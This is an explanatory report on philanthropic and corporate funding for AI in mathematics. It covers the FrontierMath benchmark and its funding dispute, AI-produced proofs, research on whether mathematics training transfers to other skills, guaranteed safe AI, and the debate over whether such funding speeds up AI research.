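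The problems come in four tiers:

- Tier 1 is roughly at the level of a hard undergraduate or olympiad problem.
- Tier 2 is at the level of an advanced graduate course.
- Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems that a doctoral student might meet early on.
- Tier 4, which Epoch added in 2025, consists of short research projects. A professor or postdoc typically spent several weeks on a question from their own field and then turned the result into a problem with a checkable answer.

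FrontierMath originally had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. A model can reason at length and run Python code, using up to 1 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). It then submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often an integer or an algebraic expression, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A program compares this answer with the correct one and gives one point or zero.

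This makes grading easy and objective, but the program doesn't check the reasoning. A model can compute small cases, spot a pattern and submit the right number without being able to prove anything. Problem writers try to choose answers that are hard to guess, but they don't always succeed. AI systems solved three Tier 4 problems around the tier's launch, but the solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified.

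### The dispute over OpenAI's money

Epoch released FrontierMath in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to make the funding public, which OpenAI gave only shortly before it announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch then named OpenAI as its sponsor but did not explain what OpenAI owned or could see.

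Complaints followed in January 2025, including a post on the forum LessWrong titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. One commenter told Epoch to get the agreement in writing and offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse. An OpenAI employee said that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all.

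Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 original problems, and Epoch needed its written permission to share them with anyone else. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except that it would get only the questions for a planned held-out set of 50. That set was not finished when OpenAI announced o3's score, so Epoch could not yet use it to check the result. Epoch was free to test any company's models and publish the scores.

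Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about any of this. Epoch acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell them an AI company was paying, and that it should have done so more systematically. So OpenAI's confidentiality terms only partly explain why the mathematicians weren't told. Some might have declined to help an AI company, or asked for different terms, if they had known.

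There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a company can benefit from access without training on them, for example by using the problems to choose between two versions of a model. Competitors without access could not do the same. A held-out set is a good safeguard because a model that had benefited from access would probably do worse on problems its developer had never seen.

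Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. It also made the arrangement for Tier 4 stricter. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private problems, while Epoch withholds the questions and solutions for the other 20.

Funding from the AI for Math Fund would have avoided the question of ownership, because the fund's grantees must publish everything. But that rule would also spoil a test like FrontierMath, which depends on keeping the answers secret. Someone has to hold those answers, preferably not a company whose models are taking the test.

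### From 5% to nearly everything

FrontierMath's Tier 4 lasted 14 months, though Epoch had warned on a sample page that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. The table shows how scores rose.

| Date | System | Score on Tier 4 | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician | 48% | Original |
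| By September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | Corrected |
| By September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The jump after May 2026 is partly due to corrections. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that month that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. After mathematicians checked the flags, the final figure was 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, two of them public. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so no system could have come close to 100% on the original set.

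The systems in the table also had different resources. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a team of AI agents with no limit on how much text they could generate, whereas Epoch's usual tests set a limit. Epoch entered the problems and collected the answers itself, without letting the developers see them.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. Astra also solved the only problem that no earlier system had solved. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was quite close to his own. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported this in an article by henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

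### What Epoch tests now

Epoch has moved on to unsolved problems with FrontierMath: Open Problems, in which a computer program checks each proposed solution. This works best when the solution is something concrete, such as an algorithm or a mathematical object with certain properties. Epoch acknowledges in *About FrontierMath: Open Problems* that requiring solutions a program can check excludes many important questions. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation rather than an AI company, paid for the benchmark.

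The other new test, FrontierMath Erdős, requires complete proofs in Lean. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online catalogue of Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solutions would each be worth a paper in a high-level journal. His selection matters because Erdős problems vary greatly in difficulty, and some had never received much attention. Companies have often publicised their solutions without making this clear. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the problems have become "a series of PR coups" for technology companies.

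*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that such announcements are poor evidence of a model's ability because companies rarely disclose how many problems their models failed on, how much the attempts cost or how much people helped. Epoch's test gives every model one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. In the first round, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none.

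With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five problems. But the computing cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release, and they don't count towards any model's score.

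Requiring Lean makes the test harder than the mathematics alone would. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, its written proof was 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Mathlib lacked a deep theorem that the written proof could cite. A model might therefore find a proof but run out of money before finishing the Lean code. As Mathlib grows, the test should become a better measure of mathematical ability.

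Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also depends on free tools from other organisations. It takes 50 of its 68 Lean statements from Formal Conjectures, an open library that Google DeepMind maintains, and checks submissions with a program from the Lean FRO. DeepMind's library is an exception to the AI for Math Fund's claim that no single laboratory has an incentive to build shared infrastructure. DeepMind tests its own systems on these statements, so it benefits from them even if competitors use them too. It has less reason to write definitions for a field that its models aren't working on.

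### Grants to mathematicians

Google DeepMind announced an AI for Math Initiative in October 2025 with five research institutes: Imperial College London, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques near Paris, the Simons Institute in Berkeley and the Tata Institute in Mumbai. The institutes receive funding from Google and access to its AI systems. The access helps mathematicians who could not otherwise afford to run these systems, but it also gives Google expert users who can find its models' weaknesses.

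A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Simons Foundation in a $15 million programme to help mathematicians check, understand and build on results from AI. The Simons Foundation (2026) announced it on 15 October. The foundation manages the grants, which will pay for activities such as workshops and conferences. OpenAI pledged $5 million and will also provide models and computing power. Anthropic pledged $5 million too, but that includes computing power and access to Claude, according to the Chinese news report *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (新智元, 2026). The programme's cash budget is therefore less than $15 million.

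The announcement came nine days after OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day. One had used +1 where its own conventions required −1, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Mathematicians were already unhappy with the companies. A month earlier, 25 Fields medallists had criticised the companies' race to solve famous problems.

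Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems and reported results on 372. It claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or roughly 6% of all the problems. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, so someone has to read the argument for the rest. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

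Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million on the whole set, less than it has pledged to help mathematicians deal with the results. Checking may well cost more than that. Justin Solomon of MIT admitted being unable to get through even the opening pages of another OpenAI proof, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A few workshops won't produce enough readers for hundreds of papers, though they could help mathematicians decide which are worth reading.

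Some mathematicians objected to the whole project. The Association for Human Mathematics told Euronews, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" (*OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million*, 2026). On this view, OpenAI created the checking work without consulting the people who would have to do it, then offered to pay for part of it. The money is still useful to mathematicians who want to understand the proofs, but it ties their agenda to whatever the companies choose to release.

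## Does funding AI for mathematics speed up AI in general?

The AI for Math Fund probably speeds up AI in general very little, because AI companies spend so much more on developing the same abilities. But several steps of the argument against the fund hold up fairly well, and the same argument applies to expMath and the Lean FRO.

### The argument for worrying

In response to Renaissance Philanthropy's launch announcement, one reader on the forum LessWrong objected that it was "not actually clear" that people should want to advance AI for mathematics. When another reader asked for a specific reason, the answer was that the fund might improve automated machine-learning research and start an intelligence explosion sooner. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do the research faster.

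The full argument has four steps:

1. Proofs in Lean provide a cheap verifiable reward.
2. Training on this reward makes a model better at reasoning.
3. Better reasoning carries over to other work, including AI research.
4. Faster AI research brings dangerous systems sooner, before anyone knows how to control them.

Some safety researchers think there is very little time left to solve that last problem. Paul Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He wants a pause in algorithmic progress at the frontier until security and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) have caught up.

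People who support AI for mathematics often accept the middle steps of this argument. Kalil expected the fund to improve AI systems' reasoning. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Jeremy Avigad says that companies are interested in mathematics partly because they think combining its precision with machine learning is the key to general intelligence.

On LessWrong, the fund's main defender agreed that mathematical AI could plausibly speed up AI research, but thought programming ability mattered more. The defender also argued that mathematical AI has a safety benefit that most other AI progress lacks.

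### Guaranteed safe AI

That benefit depends on guaranteed safe AI, a research agenda aimed at producing machine-checkable proofs that an AI system stays within a safety specification. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* summarises the paper by David Dalrymple and others that introduced the framework. The framework has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what must not happen, and a verifier that checks a proof.

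Suppose an AI system controls a power grid. The world model describes how the grid responds to each command, and the specification sets a maximum load for every line. Before the system may act, it must supply a proof that its plan keeps every line below its maximum. People could not write these proofs fast enough, so the agenda depends on AI that can write them.

A critic in the thread called this "super speculative" and said it should hardly count as an argument for the fund. The defender replied that engineers already use closely related methods to check real systems, and challenged critics to name a less speculative plan for dealing with superintelligence. Another reader suggested building the safety framework first and adding AI capabilities when they arrive. The defender said that is already the plan, but it requires some non-trivial advances in AI.

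A proof about the grid is only as good as the model of the grid, and it's much harder to write down a model of everything a superintelligent system might affect, including people. A similar question came up on the Effective Altruism Forum when Rajarshi, in *there is no systematic pipeline for graduate level formal*, asked for money to produce human-written proofs as training data for AI safety. A commenter could not see why a larger Mathlib would make AI safer, and asked what anyone would do with an AI that produced Lean proofs.

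The British research funder ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency) backs this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* says that combining world models and proofs "may be the answer". ARIA is also funding 15 smaller projects outside its programmes on ways to verify, understand and control AI systems. Each gets up to £500,000, for a total of at most £7.5 million.

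The defence was stronger in 2024 than it is now. AI companies have since produced very capable provers with little help from philanthropy, so automated proof is less likely to be what holds guaranteed safe AI back. World models and specifications are further behind, and most of the AI for Math Fund's projects don't address them. A funder who wanted to help guaranteed safe AI today would probably do better to fund work on world models and specifications directly.

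### Does training on mathematics improve other abilities?

For *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight Chinese model, on mathematics problems alone. They trained one version to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics contest from 13.0% to 55.7%, on a programming test from 29.7% to 40.6%, and on graduate-level science questions from 42.6% to 57.7%. The version trained to imitate solutions got worse at programming, and its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference between the two methods when they compared more than 20 existing models.

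Their results probably overstate the transfer. The largest gain outside mathematics was on ACPBench, a test of planning, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ACPBench score of 54.3% for the same model before training. In the first evaluation, the model may have been able to answer many of the questions but failed to give the answers in the required form. Without ACPBench, the average gain on the other three tests of non-mathematical reasoning is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 20.8 with it.

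This kind of problem is common. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model initially scored 13% on a standard mathematics test, largely because it did not follow the answer template.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found less evidence of transfer in *Breaking Barriers*. They used 16 tests to compare 18 models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 points on tasks like those in their training and lost 3.2 points on other tasks. They then trained a small model on 40,000 mathematics problems. It improved at programming but got worse at a group of tasks that included law, finance and medicine. This model had about a ninth as many parameters as the one Huan and colleagues used, and it had already learned from a stronger reasoning model, so it may have had less to gain.

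Cheng and colleagues gave the same 48,000 mathematics problems to Qwen and to Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table shows some of the scores, in percent, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
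| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

On four of the six tests outside mathematics, one model's score rose while the other's fell. Gemma also gained much less at mathematics, so it had less improvement to carry over. Unlike Qwen, it had already had instruction training.

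Cheng and colleagues explain the pattern by changes in the strategies a model uses. Training on mathematics makes some strategies more common and others rarer, so a model improves at a new task if the strategies that became common work well on it, and gets worse if the task needs one that training suppressed. When they sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 afterwards. Reinforcement learning can also introduce strategies that were rare or absent before. About 13% of the trained model's answers used one that did not appear in any of the 16 earlier answers to the same question.

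Programming is the most important case for the acceleration argument because so much AI research is writing code. The evidence that training on mathematics improves programming is fairly good, except for Gemma, but other kinds of training may work about as well. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 mathematics problems, and its score on a programming test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. When they instead used 5,000 ordinary chat prompts, with another AI model scoring the responses, the score reached 82.3%. Most of the gains in mathematics and programming were already there after 1,000 prompts.

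Gains from training on other kinds of work also transfer to different tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training on office work, with no software engineering tasks, raised a model's score on a software engineering test from 20.5% to 26.3%. If AI companies can get similar improvements from chat prompts and office work, a shortage of mathematics data would not have slowed them for long.

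These experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and far less training than a leading company would use. The strongest models may have exhausted the easy gains, in which case hard mathematics could help them more than it helped these small ones. The four main studies rewarded correct final answers, while much of the AI for Math Fund's money goes to formal proof in Lean. Finding the right name in Mathlib is a useful skill, but it isn't obvious that learning it would help a model design an AI experiment.

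### How much difference the money makes

Even if all four steps are right, the fund speeds up AI only if its grants cause something that would not have happened otherwise. The LessWrong critic who called guaranteed safe AI speculative also doubted that they would, and thought the fund might have no effect except to slightly speed up what Google DeepMind would do anyway.

The companies' revenue supports this view. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. At that rate, the two companies would take in the fund's whole $31.5 million in about 2 hours and 45 minutes.

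If the two companies spent 1% of their revenue on mathematical AI, that would be $1 billion a year, about 32 times what XTX has committed to the fund since 2024. Revenue is not the same as research spending, though, and most of it does not go to mathematics.

The best reply is that shared infrastructure has a larger effect than the amount spent on it suggests. An open dataset helps every AI company instead of only the one that owns it, and the fund requires its grantees to publish everything. This effect is partly deliberate, since the aims Renaissance Philanthropy lists for the fund include larger, more varied and better datasets for training AI models.

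Developers use such material. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes a model trained on Lean code from GitHub and datasets from several other groups. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026), by researchers at Princeton and Rutgers, uses 832 Lean projects that formalize research mathematics. Training a model on the code in these projects raised the share of complete proofs it could write from 11% to 20%.

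Suppose that ten companies use everything the fund pays for, and that each would otherwise have spent the full $31.5 million to build it. The fund would then have saved them $315 million, which is only about 28 hours of revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic. This assumption overstates the savings, because no company would want to replicate every project, and most would have little use for student fellowships and workshops.

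Money is an incomplete measure, however, since some things take years no matter how much a company spends. Mathlib was one of them for most of its history, because hundreds of volunteers had to agree on definitions that would fit together. A company that started from nothing in 2023 could not have bought the result quickly. The people who built Mathlib and Lean may therefore have accelerated AI for mathematics much more than one would expect from their budgets.

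A grant in 2026 is less likely to have this effect. Companies already have Mathlib, and their models can write large amounts of Lean themselves. The fund's 50 statements from the *Annals of Mathematics* are valuable because mathematicians reviewed them, but AlphaProof had trained on about 80 million machine-written statements before the fund's existed. The reviewed statements seem more useful for testing a prover than for training one. Good tests can also speed up research by showing developers what to fix, though companies now have many hard mathematics problems to use as tests.

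### Moving mathematicians into AI

The critic who doubted that the fund would matter much still worried that its grants could redirect "a lot of brainpower" from mathematics to AI capabilities. The critic also wrote that the grants would mostly attract people who want to move as fast as possible without thinking about the risks.

Mathematicians are leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups such as Harmonic and Axiom, according to Quanta Magazine. Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to prove that a well-known optimization method converges, a question that had been open for 42 years. A few months later, he took leave to work at OpenAI. In the LessWrong post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a mathematician writes that leading researchers are joining OpenAI without having considered existential risk "for five minutes".

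The fund is probably not responsible for much of this. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, $31.5 million pays for about 210 years of one researcher's work, spread over dozens of projects. The AI companies can offer much higher salaries and access to unreleased models, and Ryu's story suggests that using the models can make mathematicians much more interested in working there. Grants could keep some people at universities who would otherwise leave. But a young mathematician who spends two years writing Lean on a grant becomes better qualified for a job at Axiom or Harmonic, so the fund may still train some of the companies' future employees.

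Some mathematicians go into safety instead. Commenters on the same post mention Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and left to do safety work at OpenAI. They also mention a new public collection of open problems in AI safety for mathematicians. The post's author did not expect to recruit many colleagues to alignment research and thought persuading them not to join a frontier lab would be easier. A funder with this worry could pay for mathematical work on safety to give interested mathematicians an alternative.

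### Does mathematics predict progress elsewhere?

AI's progress in mathematics could be a good predictor of its progress in other fields, even if mathematics grants don't cause that wider progress. The same increases in computing power and improvements in training might drive both, with AI improving at mathematics first because the answers are easy to check.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. After watching AI improve in fields with checkable answers, he now expects it to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, because automated research would compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

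Like mathematics, AI research produces many results that a program can score, such as whether a change to training improved a model. But Lean can check a proof with little computation and near certainty, while a large training experiment may take weeks, cost millions of dollars and give a misleading result. Researchers must also decide which experiments are worth running, and no program can score that decision in advance. Progress in mathematics is therefore better evidence about the measurable parts of AI research than about AI research as a whole.

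Most paid work is further from mathematics. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

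According to the same release, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at about 21% of the freelance projects, though it had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics. A client may want a design that looks good or a video with no distracting mistakes, and there is no equivalent of Lean that can reliably score such things millions of times during training.

But the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% took 13 months. The best FrontierMath score rose from about 5% to 48% in the ten months to May 2026. The two percentages measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between mathematics and paid work looks more like a delay of several months than a permanent one. Assuming in 2025 that the two were unrelated would have led to badly wrong forecasts for 2026.

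In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes to sceptics that the models' poor ability to learn limits their productivity, and that it is "totally wrong" to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. His forecast depends on AI first automating AI research and then using that research to fix such weaknesses.

Well-informed people who have seen the same year of mathematical results still disagree about how likely this is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

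### Solving problems and understanding them

Some leading mathematicians think that solved problems are a poor measure of progress even within mathematics. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Mathematicians value a solution mainly because it usually comes with new understanding, and an AI system can produce a solution without that understanding.

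This weakens the forecast for fields where people must understand an answer before they can use it, but it does much less to address the worry about acceleration. An AI system that found a better training method would speed up AI research even if nobody understood why the method worked, and that lack of understanding would make the result harder to control.

The question also matters for how funders spend their money, as a dispute at Caltech showed. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, students there planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems. Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged $1 million in computing credits. Several thousand people signed an open letter against the event, partly because they expected a flood of poor mathematics and thought AI companies would take credit for the students' work.

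After Tao and a Caltech professor brought the two sides together, they changed the goal to finding new proofs of old results, such as a theorem whose existing proof is more than 250 pages long. OpenAI and Anthropic left, and XTX Markets and a nonprofit that Tao leads then provided money and logistical help. The new format gives teams 40 hours to work on the problems, and some teams then spend two months revising their results with mentors. People have to judge the results because Lean accepts any correct proof, even an incomprehensible one.
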